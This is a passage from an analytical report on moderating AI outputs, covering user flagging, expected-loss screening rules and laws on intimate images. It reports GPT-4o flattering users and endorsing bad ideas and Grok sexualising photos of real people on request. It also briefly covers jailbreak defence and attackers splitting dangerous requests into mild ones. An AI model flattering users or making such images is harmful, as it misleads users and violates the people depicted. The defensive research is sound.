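A flag can correspond only loosely to a rule. In the interviews, Zhang and colleagues found that participants decided by conscience whether to flag a post, then picked the closest category on the menu. Few had read the platform's rules. One participant sometimes flagged posts without looking at them because he trusted the friend who asked. He also "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would spread and attract more flags, so an engineer studying his likes would have misinterpreted them. Another participant did not report a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying, because she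 expected Twitter to treat it as opinion.

The researchers chose only people who already flagged, and deliberately favoured those from marginalised groups, who meet more abuse. Their findings show the kinds of reasons people have but not how common each is. Even these committed participants were less inclined to flag after platforms ignored them.

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer might mean that it was false, rude or too long. The operator may also have the prompt and the rest of the conversation, which give a reviewer more context than a moderator usually has for a single post. But a reviewer still cannot tell from these what the user did with the answer or whether it harmed anyone else.

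### Four procedures compared

How much users should take part in a decision depends partly on how much effort it takes them. Chang, Segura and Zhang (2024), in *Decentralizing Content Moderation*, used game theory to compare central review, flagging, counter-notice and voting. In their model, an item does harm *h* to one person and has value *v* to another. The platform should remove the item if *h* is greater than *v*, but it knows neither number. When it has to decide, it removes the item with a fixed probability *p*, which everyone knows. A user who sends a notice spends time and effort worth *c*.

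The platform decides on every item under central review, but under flagging it decides only if the harmed person complains. Complaining is worthwhile for that person when *p* times *h* exceeds *c*. Counter-notice also lets the creator reply to the complaint. If the creator does not reply, the item comes down. If the creator does, the complainant must either drop the case or incur *c* again to get a decision from the platform.

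The table gives an invented example of the three procedures, with *p* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.1. Harm and value are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. To keep the game simple, both people know both numbers. The figures are rounded total losses over 1,000 disputes.

| Procedure | Wrongful removals | Harmful items left up | Users' effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central review | 83 | 83 | 0 | 167 |
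| Flagging | 43 | 84 | 80 | 207 |
| Counter-notice | 18 | 45 | 160 | 223 |

Counter-notice reduces both errors because people with little at stake back down before the platform makes its more or less random choice. Chang and colleagues conclude that, of the four procedures, counter-notice produces the least wrongful removal and voting leaves up the smallest amount of harmful material. Under voting, all users vote once somebody complains, and the item is certain to be removed if enough of them object. But every vote counts equally, however strongly the voter feels, so many mildly annoyed people can remove something that a few value highly.

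The draft presents these rankings as true for every value of *p* and *c*, but a right of reply protects creators only if they have a fair chance of winning. If the platform sides with complainants nine times out of ten and *c* is still 0.1, even the creator who values an item most gains nothing by replying, so nobody does. Counter-notice then removes everything that people complain about, whereas simple flagging would leave a tenth of it up.

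Chang and colleagues also rank central review worst on both wrongful removals and harmful items left up. Their formula makes central review's wrongful removals six times too large, and they cannot be right that it leaves up more harmful material than flagging. Both methods use the same *p*, but flagging applies it only to items that draw a complaint, so flagging must leave up at least as much.

In principle, a longer exchange can eliminate errors. Chang and colleagues describe a contest in which arguing uses up both sides' resources and continues until one gives up. In their model, the side with less at stake always gives up first, so the right side wins. They compare the contest to the talk pages where Wikipedia editors argue about an article. In practice, one side may outlast the other just because it has more free time.

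Such a contest also takes a lot of effort from users. When Chang and colleagues account for that effort, the best procedure is to decide immediately, based on whether the content does more harm than good on average, as a spam filter does. This is close to pre-screening by category. The case for involving users is therefore strongest where mistakes do a lot of harm compared with the effort of arguing about them.

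The model suits AI outputs that people share, such as a generated picture that its maker values and the person depicted wants removed. It is of little use for private chats, where the same user may both value an answer and be harmed by it, and no one else is there to object.

### Faults that users found first

Ordinary users have found faults that developers' tests missed. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied several cases, including Twitter's photo-cropping tool. In 2020 users noticed that its previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they posted test pictures to check. Twitter had tested for racial and gender bias before launch and found none. Its later research found a modest bias towards white people and a larger one towards women, and the company moved away from automatic cropping.

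OpenAI had a similar surprise in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's automated evaluations and small trials with users had looked good, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Users soon posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launching it. A classifier for weapons or hate speech would not have flagged most of the flattering answers.

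Both cases support the claim that release reveals unforeseen faults, but they are weaker evidence for flags. The users complained in public, where others could try the same test and compare results. One odd crop or one gushing answer, reported privately through a form, might have looked like an accident. Crawford and Gillespie proposed a more public system, modelled on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where users could argue about an item and see how earlier complaints had ended. An AI operator could do this for shared outputs, but publishing private chats for strangers to discuss would create a new harm.

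### Learning from a few reports

An operator who waits for reports needs to learn quickly from each one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence could improve after seeing a single example of each type of jailbreak. They had a language model write many variations on each example, a step they call proliferation, and compared five ways of using the results. The best method was training a prompt classifier on the variations. It cut the success rate of attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks of other types by more than 15.

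These results weaken the objection that flags are too rare to teach a system anything. They do not show how long a repair takes in a deployed system, where someone has to notice and confirm the attack, then check that the new filter does not block too much else. Anthropic's June 2026 repair, which dealt with a single reported technique, took eighteen days.

Users are also more likely to report the first example of a problem when the system has failed them, for instance by inventing a legal case or misreading a bank statement, than when they have jailbroken it.

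## The case for deciding by how much harm an output could do

When an AI misreads a bank statement, waiting for a user to report the error usually does limited harm, but waiting for a report about instructions for growing a dangerous virus could be disastrous. On the third view, an operator should therefore screen for severe harms before release and rely on flags for the rest. Chiao and Harel come close to this position in reserving prevention for narrowly defined, high-stakes speech. Meta applies a version of it by searching for severe violations itself and waiting for reports of milder ones.

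Most outputs fall between the virus and the bank statement, so an operator needs to compare them by the severity of the possible harm, the chance that a flag will arrive in time, the classifier's confidence and the value of the answer to an innocent user. Courts have weighed risks similarly. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner is careless if he skips a precaution that would cost less than the loss from an accident multiplied by the accident's probability.

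### The expected-loss rule

Suppose the operator releases a harmful output. Let *H* be the harm it does if it stays up, *r* the chance that somebody flags it and the operator removes it, and *d* the share of the harm that occurs before removal. With probability 1 − *r* the output stays up and does its full harm, *H*. With probability *r* it comes down after doing harm of *dH*. The expected harm from releasing it, *L*, is therefore:

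*L* = (1 − *r*)*H* + *rdH* = *H*(1 − *r*(1 − *d*))

The operator does not know whether a given output is harmful. It has only the classifier's estimate, *p*, of the probability. Releasing the output does expected harm of *pL*. Blocking it loses the value of an acceptable output, *B*, with probability 1 − *p*. Blocking is better when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

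The table shows some cases with illustrative numbers. *B* is set at 1, so one unit of harm equals the loss of one acceptable answer.

| Case | *H* | *r* | *d* | *L* | Block if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, flags work well | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 190 | 0.5% |
| Severe harm, nobody flags | 1,000 | 0 | any | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Mild harm, flags work fairly well | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 45% |
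| Mild harm, nobody flags | 2 | 0 | any | 2 | 33% |

The severe harm might be a fake sexual image in a public gallery, and the mild one a wrong opening time for a museum. At a threshold of 0.5%, the operator is willing to block 190 acceptable outputs to stop one harmful one, compared with only about one at a threshold of 45%.

Good flagging cannot make up for a large difference in severity. Flags would have to prevent 99.88% of the severe harm before the operator could treat that output like the mild one. For weapon instructions, *L* is close to *H*, because *r* is near 0 and *d* may be near 1. A lack of flags does not by itself justify heavy screening, since the operator should still release an answer that could do only mild harm in a private chat unless the classifier puts the probability that it is harmful at one third or more.

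The value of an acceptable answer varies too. If a weaker model answers a blocked question, as usually happens with Fable 5, the user loses only part of the value. If *B* falls from 1 to 0.2, the threshold in the first mild case drops from 45% to 14%. A parent asking whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of medicine could lose far more than the average user. With *B* at 50, the threshold in the first severe case rises from 0.5% to 21%.

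The rule works only if the classifier's scores are true probabilities, and a score can be badly wrong when harmful examples are far more common in the training data than in real traffic. Suppose 44% of the training examples are harmful, as in Li and colleagues' collection, and the classifier scores an output at 50%. If only 0.5% of real outputs are harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.6%. That is just high enough to block the output under the first severe threshold and far too low under either mild one. An operator that reads the raw score as a probability would block the output under every threshold.

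The operator can also hold a doubtful output for a person to check. Suppose the reviewer always decides correctly, and the staff time and delay count as a loss of 0.3. Review is then the best choice in the first severe case when the probability that the output is harmful is between about 0.16% and 70%. In the first mild case, the range is 25% to 70%. Severe harms therefore need many more reviewers for the same traffic. Review may be practical for a picture that someone wants to publish, but few people would wait for a reviewer in the middle of a conversation.

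### When a screen is worth running

A sensible threshold does not guarantee that a screen is worth having. Every output has to pass through it, and users may wait slightly longer for all of them. The screen is worth running when:

base rate × share of harmful outputs caught × *L* > false-positive rate × *B* + cost of delay per output

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and the screen catches 90% of harmful outputs and blocks 0.05% of acceptable ones, which is about the share of all queries that Anthropic's newest screen refused in its trial. Suppose also that delay reduces the value of each answer by a thousandth. Among a million outputs, the screen stops 90 harmful ones, which prevents harm of 90*L*. It also blocks about 500 acceptable ones, which loses the value of 500 answers, and the delays lose the value of another 1,000. The screen is worth running only if *L* exceeds 1,500 ÷ 90,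 or about 17.

The screen prevents harm of 17,100 in the first severe case, where *L* is 190, but only 108 in the first mild case. It costs 1,500 in both. Delay accounts for two thirds of that cost, so a screen whose delay users do not notice would be worth running once *L* exceeded about 6.

The same arithmetic can justify screening for extremely rare harms. If only 1 output in 10 million is harmful, *L* must exceed about 17,000 for screening to be worthwhile. An operator that thinks a pandemic would be worse than losing many millions of answers would still run the screen.

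Factual errors are far more common than weapon instructions, which may be a reason to screen for them, but they are also harder for software to recognise. Suppose 1 answer in 100 contains an error, and a screen catches half of these while blocking 10% of correct answers. Screening is then worthwhile only if *L* exceeds about 20, well above the 1.2 for the museum's opening time. A screen's accuracy can matter as much as the harm it prevents, so outputs should not be divided by severity alone.

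### What the rule leaves out

People disagree about *H*, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If one operator puts the harm in the first severe case at 100 and another puts it at 10,000, their thresholds are 5% and 0.05%. Improving the classifier cannot settle this disagreement. A censor can also use the same formula by setting a high *H* for political criticism.

Some harms also accumulate over many outputs. In the earlier example of biased salary advice, the harm from one answer might be 0.01, so the operator would block the answer only if 99% sure of the bias. A million such answers do a total harm of 10,000. Because no single answer looks bad enough to block, the remedy is to correct the model. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by splitting a dangerous project into questions that each seem mild.

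Flags can also lead to the removal of acceptable outputs. Let *w* be the chance that an acceptable output is removed after a mistaken or dishonest flag. Release no longer guarantees that people can keep the output, so the threshold becomes (1 − *w*)*B* / ((1 − *w*)*B* + *L*). If *w* is 0.2, the threshold in the first mild case falls from 45% to 40%. In practice it would fall less, because people get some use from an output before it is removed. An operator that counts wrongful blocks but not wrongful removals will overestimate how well flags work.

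### How the law sorts harms

Legislators have made similar divisions without using numbers. Most of the duties below apply to services where people share content, so they cover a published AI picture more clearly than an AI's private answer to a user.

| Harm | Before people see it | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | UK codes recommend that many services check uploads against databases | UK and US services must report what they find to a national body |
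| Intimate images without consent | UK codes recommend similar checks, and EU law requires safeguards in AI image generators | US platforms have 48 hours to act on a valid request, and a 2026 UK Act sets the same limit |
| Terrorism | EU services that authorities find to be exposed to it must take protective measures | EU services have one hour to obey an official removal order |
| Copyright infringement | EU sharing platforms must make best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified | US platforms must act promptly on a notice to keep their protection from damages |
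| Defamation | No general duty to check | UK and EU platforms can lose legal protection if they ignore a valid notice, while US law largely shields them from liability for users' statements |
| Factual error | No general duty to check | No general duty to remove |

The duties broadly become stricter as the harm becomes worse, but copyright is an exception. A pirated song does less damage than a terrorist video, yet under EU law platforms are expected to keep identified songs out in advance. A likely reason is that software can recognise a song it has on file. Defamation is harder to screen for because software cannot determine whether an accusation is true, such as a claim that a neighbour stole a parcel. Requiring platforms to screen for it would therefore block many true accusations along with false ones.

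The one-hour limit for terrorist material also differs from ordinary flagging because it starts when a public authority orders the removal. The platform does not have to decide within an hour whether a stranger's complaint is right.

### Matching known images

Software can recognise a known picture without identifying what it shows. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, recommends hash matching, which its *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) describes as turning harmful images into digital fingerprints, or hashes. In one simple version, the software shrinks a picture to 64 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than the average, producing a string of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture or slightly changing its colours alters only a few digits, so the software reports a match when the string is close enough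 to one in a database. Services use more elaborate versions of the same principle.

A victim can add a picture to such a database without showing it to anyone. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people create the hash on their own device, and participating platforms receive only the hash. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) makes clear that a platform that finds a match still has to judge whether the content is illegal.

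Matching can therefore turn one report into a check on every later upload. Because it is accurate and fast, it can be worth running even for fairly mild harms. In the earlier example of a million outputs with 100 harmful ones, suppose matching catches 90, blocks one acceptable output by mistake and causes delays worth 10. Matching is then worth running if *L* exceeds 0.12. This helps explain why platforms match songs and films as well as child abuse images.

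Matching outputs against a database does much less for AI outputs that nobody has seen before. An image generator can make a new fake in seconds, and the fake will match nothing in the database, so the generator's operator needs a classifier to stop it. Once somebody has reported the fake, matching helps other platforms keep out further copies, though it can miss a copy that someone has altered enough.

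UK rules have extended matching during 2026. In November, Ofcom tightened its rules on child abuse material (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such material, says the changes cover more sites, including pornography services (*Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*). Ofcom also told services to report child abuse content they detected to the National Crime Agency once a new duty took effect on 7 April (*Online safety industry bulletin March 2026*, 2026).

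The codes recommend matching for intimate images from 30 September. Ofcom (2026) lets a platform use another method if the platform can show that it works equally well. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the underlying duties. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography sites. Several services had blocked UK visitors, which protects people in Britain from seeing the images there but leaves the images online for everyone else.

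### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The European Union has gone further by regulating the AI systems that make the images. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the legislators' reasons, which are close to the case for a high *H*. It describes such images as sexual violence, with potentially lasting psychological harm, and says the tools enable abuse on a large scale.

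The ban covers only some of the image generators that could be misused. The law's official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits a company from marketing a system that it intends to make the forbidden images. It also prohibits marketing a system if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images with it without significant technical changes and the company lacks adequate safeguards. To be adequate, the safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that the company observes or others report.

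A button for reporting fake nudes would therefore not be enough on its own, and neither would a filter whose maker ignored reports that people were getting around it. The law allows different kinds of safeguards. The European Union's examples include removing material from training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering outputs, and acting on notices from the public. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of making them.

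The legislators also tried to limit false positives. The ban on intimate images applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoonish ones. It does not prevent a company from building an app for trying on clothes or a medical tool that shows a body with the patient's explicit consent. It also does not cover edits to an existing nude picture that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of any sexual activity.

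Companies that publish their models for anyone to run cannot screen what users later make. The law therefore requires corrective measures that are reasonable given how the company distributed the system. A company that controls access through a website can do much more, including following up reports of misuse. People and businesses also break the law if they deliberately use the system to make the banned material, but not if they produce it accidentally.

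Fines for breaking the EU's ban on AI nudification can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Yet nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. But the operators of these sites were never going to screen out the images the sites exist to sell, so stopping them depends on authorities acting against the sites.

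### Notice and action under the Digital Services Act

Banning a generator does not remove the pictures it has already made. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, discusses the ban alongside the reporting and remedies available under the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms. Under that Act, services that store users' content must let anyone report material they consider illegal. The person reporting it has to explain why it is illegal and give its exact location. The service must then make a timely, careful and objective decision and tell that person the result.

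The Act sets no fixed number of hours for these decisions. It gives priority to reports from trusted flaggers (organisations with recognised expertise) and requires services to give reasons to users whose content they remove. Larger platforms must also let both the person who reported the content and the user who posted it appeal. Platforms can suspend people who frequently send obviously unfounded reports. This partly addresses wrongful removal, which the expected-loss rule leaves out.

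The Act also prohibits governments from requiring services to monitor everything their users store. Its general approach is therefore to have services act on reports, with stricter laws for particular harms. This approach suits the false accusation against the neighbour once somebody has posted it, provided the accusation is illegal under national law. It fits a private answer less well, because the Act's duties concern content that users supply, whereas the operator's own model wrote the answer. The Act also does not require anyone to remove an answer merely because it is wrong.

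### The American 48-hour rule

For intimate images published without consent, the US Congress chose removal on request. In October 2023, classmates of two high school students had used AI tools to make fake explicit images from the students' social media photos (Miers, 2025, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*). The Take It Down Act (*119th Congress Public Law 12*) made it a crime to publish certain intimate images, real or fake, without consent, and gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal.

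A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a short statement that the person in it did not consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, but not altered versions or new fakes of the same person. Enforcement began on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warns of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

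The process is somewhat like the one for copyright, as American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act* notes, but it protects the person who posted the image less. US copyright law lets an uploader send a counter-notice, after which the platform generally restores the material unless the copyright owner sues. The Take It Down Act has no counter-notice step. In Chang and colleagues' model, a right of reply reduced wrongful removals because people with weak complaints backed down.

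The Act also makes wrongly keeping an image much more expensive for the platform than wrongly removing one. The platform can be penalized for leaving up an image it should have removed, but it isn't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith if the image's publication appeared unlawful. Suppose a platform loses $10 in goodwill when it removes a lawful image. Under the expected-loss rule, with the maximum penalty as *L*, it should remove any image with more than about a 0.02% chance of being illegal. Even if only 1 violation in 100 led to a penalty, the threshold would be about 1.8%.

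This supports Miers's objection that the Act is "a weapon of mass censorship", although she agrees the images do serious harm. The calculation assumes the platform cares only about its own costs, and requiring a signed statement should discourage some false requests. But the law gives a platform little reason to spend an hour examining a doubtful case when it can remove the image in seconds.

Many private chatbots are probably outside the removal duty. It applies mainly to services open to the public that primarily provide a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. The FTC has nevertheless warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to give people no way to request the removal of images from their platforms. A removal process can help someone who finds a fake of herself on a platform, but it can't remove a fake that the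 user has downloaded.

### The gap in UK law

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search services, services that publish pornography and services where users share content with one another. AI content that users share falls under the same duties as anything else they post. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that Ofcom expects such services to restrict prompts and outputs, detect illegal material and give victims a way to have it removed.

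Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not regulate everything the chatbot generates. For example, Ofcom could investigate the spread of fake sexual images on the social network X, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok chatbot.

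The Act thus left a gap in private chats, where flags are least likely to help. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, but this law puts the duty on the user and does not require the chatbot's operator to screen anything.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers close the gap by extending the Online Safety Act to illegal AI content and services that can produce it, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains. The Act also creates offences of making or supplying tools for generating intimate images of people or child sexual abuse images. It requires platforms and search services to act within 48 hours of a report about an intimate image.

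Under the 2026 Act, ministers can also appoint trusted flaggers and set up a register of intimate images that services would have to remove and block. The register would combine flagging and screening, as hash matching does, because one victim's report could prevent later uploads to other services. In September 2026, Ofcom said it would consult by the end of the year on changing its codes to reflect the 48-hour rule.

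The power over chatbots does not yet impose duties on their operators. On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use it, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Its proposals would require operators to assess the risk of illegal content and take steps to reduce it. The government notes that harm in long, private conversations is harder for parents and regulators to find.

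### App-store rules

App stores can impose duties on private chatbots without legislation. Google Play, the main store for Android phones, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Developers are supposed to use these reports to improve their filtering and moderation. They must also prevent their apps from generating content that the store prohibits, such as material that exploits children, so they still have to check outputs even though users can report them.

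Apple makes a similar division for apps with user-generated content. Its rules require developers to have a method for filtering objectionable material, give users a way to report what gets through, and respond to reports promptly. Neither store gives developers a formula for deciding which milder harms to leave for users to report.

Google's requirement covers conversations that the UK's Online Safety Act can miss, because it applies to apps whether or not users can share their chats. But the rule focuses on offensive content, so users may not think to report a polite answer that gives the wrong dose of medicine. App stores also have no control over services that people reach through a web browser, such as the nudification sites that remained online after the EU's ban.

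## How much harm is done before a flag is answered

Flagging harmful outputs is useful only if the operator can respond before the outputs have done most of their damage. In the expected-loss rule, *d* is the share of the harm that occurs before removal. For a public post, researchers can estimate *d* from how quickly people stop paying attention to it.

### Half-life

The half-life of a post is the time in which it receives half of all the attention it will ever get. If attention decays exponentially, half of what remains arrives during each further half-life, so a quarter is still to come after two half-lives and an eighth after three. An operator that removes the post at time *t* after publication is too late to prevent this share of the harm:

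*d* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the half-life. The formula treats harm as proportional to attention, which is roughly right for a humiliating picture.

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, quote half-lives that S. M. Graffius estimated for several platforms. The table applies the formula to four of them.

| Platform | Half-life | Harm done before removal at 1 hour | At 24 hours | At 48 hours |
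|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 33% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 3% | 56% | 81% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 0.3% | 8% | 15% |

On Twitter, 24 hours is 60 half-lives, so removing a post then prevents almost nothing. On YouTube, 24 hours is about a ninth of one half-life, so 92% of the attention is still to come. To keep *d* below 10%, an operator would have to act within about four minutes on Twitter and 32 hours on YouTube.

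The harm starts at publication, but the legal deadline for removal often starts only when someone complains. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on Instagram a day after it was posted and immediately sends a valid removal request under the Take It Down Act. If the platform takes the full 48 hours allowed, the picture stays up for 72 hours and receives about 92% of the attention it would get if left up.

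### Why late removal can still help

Attention on social media has a longer tail than an exponential curve allows. Schneider and Rizoiu use a power law, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. In their model, the share of a post's direct responses still to come after time *t* is:

(*c* / (*c* + *t*))^*θ*

The constant *c* is the wait before people react, set at 30 seconds. The exponent *θ* is larger when people forget a post faster. The model was fitted to about 758,000 tweets from the second half of 2022, on climate change denial (#climatescam) and American nationalism (#americafirst). The typical half-life for #climatescam was about 7.5 minutes. After 24 hours, the model still leaves about 14% of the direct responses to come, while an exponential curve with the same half-life would leave practically none.

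The model also counts the responses to those responses. Each harmful post directly produces *n* more harmful posts on average, and *n* was typically 0.75 for #climatescam. One post therefore leads to 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, or 4 posts in total, including itself. If the platform removes every harmful post 24 hours after it appears, each produces only about 0.65 others, and the total falls by 29%, to about 2.8. For #americafirst, where *n* was 0.44, the reduction is 13%.

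Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that a 24-hour deadline can reduce harm even on a platform as fast as Twitter. The deadline helps most with the most contagious posts, because removing one also prevents the posts that would have followed, so they suggest that flaggers concentrate on those. In the #climatescam case, 71% of the harmful posts would still appear under a 24-hour deadline. By the same formula, about 53% would still appear under a one-hour deadline.

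Even the 29% depends on the platform finding every harmful descendant and removing each one within 24 hours of it appearing. If the platform removes only the original post, the reduction is about 10%. The model also counts posts, not readers, and assumes that harmful posts spread the same way as harmless ones on the same topic.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed time limit for removing content, though Schneider and Rizoiu treat 24 hours as one of its requirements. Some earlier national laws did set one, as *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) explains. Germany, for example, gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content.

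A platform can prevent more if it acts against a whole topic. In a simulation for *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, stopping all posts about a false story within 30 minutes cut the total by 93.8%, and doing so after four hours cut it by 55.6%. The researchers call these assumptions generous, since a platform would have to notice the story, check the facts and remove everything in that time. Removing every post would also silence people correcting the story.

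These results apply to an AI-generated picture on a social network, where other users can share it like any other post. They provide little evidence about an answer in a private chat, where the only reader may be finished with it in a minute.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

Removing a post also does not remove copies that people have already saved. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. According to the company's figures in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views, and the first report arrived 29 minutes after it started, 12 minutes after it had ended.

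Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, at least 95% of them after the broadcast ended. Rosen does not say how many views came after the first user report, so we can't tell how many a faster response would have prevented. Facebook did not prioritize that first report because it fast-tracked reports about recently ended broadcasts only when they concerned suicide, and the user had selected a different reason.

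Before Facebook knew about the video, someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, a message board. In the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they were posted, so about one copy in five got past the upload check. Facebook had hashed the original, but people filmed their televisions, recorded their screens and edited the video to avoid detection. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies. It also began matching the soundtrack to catch copies whose pictures had changed too much to match.

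For every view of the original, people tried to upload about 375 copies, so finding the original mattered mainly because Facebook then knew what to block. If someone had reported the video ten minutes sooner, Facebook could have started blocking copies sooner, but it could not have removed copies already on other sites.

Rosen also explained why Facebook had not stopped the live broadcast. Its classifiers needed thousands of examples of such videos, which are rare, and might have mistaken video games for real attacks. Reviewers could then have missed real emergencies among the false alarms. Facebook rejected a broadcast delay because there were millions of live videos a day, and a delay would also have delayed users' reports.

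These objections are weaker for AI outputs. Delaying a video is pointless if nobody checks it before it airs, but an AI operator can run a classifier on a picture before posting it. The shortage of examples is also easier to overcome, since Anthropic trained its chemical-weapons screen on synthetic examples.

### Grok's public image editor

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users in public threads on X. In December 2025, xAI let it edit images. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that someone making a fake nude previously had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and then publish it elsewhere. Grok combined these steps, so no one could intervene between making the picture and publishing it.

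The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million would be sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the average at 190 sexualised images a minute, and the number showing children at about 23,000.

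The figure for children implies only about 101 such images in the sample, so chance could make it a fifth too high or too low. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photos, or determine whether anyone had consented. The larger figure of 3 million may therefore include images of people who had asked for them. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively counted only images of women and estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised.

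Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's first response, a warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Those consequences are removal and suspension, which begin only after the picture is public.

Removal could hardly keep up at that rate. During the 24-minute half-life of one post, Grok would have produced about 4,560 more sexualised images. At 30 seconds per image, reviewing them as they appeared would have required 95 people on duty at all times. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although X also had its own moderators. Particle.news reports CCDH's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of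 minors remained accessible.

X began restricting the tool itself on 9 January, when it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in photos.

### What the restrictions left in place

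Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied Grok after both restrictions had taken effect. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they repeatedly collected the newest conversations from Grok's public replies page, about 2 million in total. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. They used a vision-language model to pick out 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to request a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. One researcher checked all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

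X's restrictions therefore did not stop Grok from making the pictures they were meant to prevent. More than half of the confirmed requests were to put someone in a sexualised outfit. The study cannot show whether the restrictions reduced the problem, because it has no comparable figures from before January. Its 3% is not comparable with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted all sexualised images, while the Delft researchers counted only conversations in which a user asked Grok to sexualise a real person and it did.

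The true rate may be higher than 3%, since X may have removed some of the 1,436 sets of images that the researchers could not retrieve. If all 1,436 had been abusive, the rate would be about 5.8%. The researchers also saw only public conversations.

The study's confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for about a fifth of the cases, so suspending a few people quickly would have helped. But even if X had banned every user immediately after their first picture, 839 of the 1,526 cases would still have occurred. Bans might do somewhat better than this suggests, because the sample caught only some of each user's requests.

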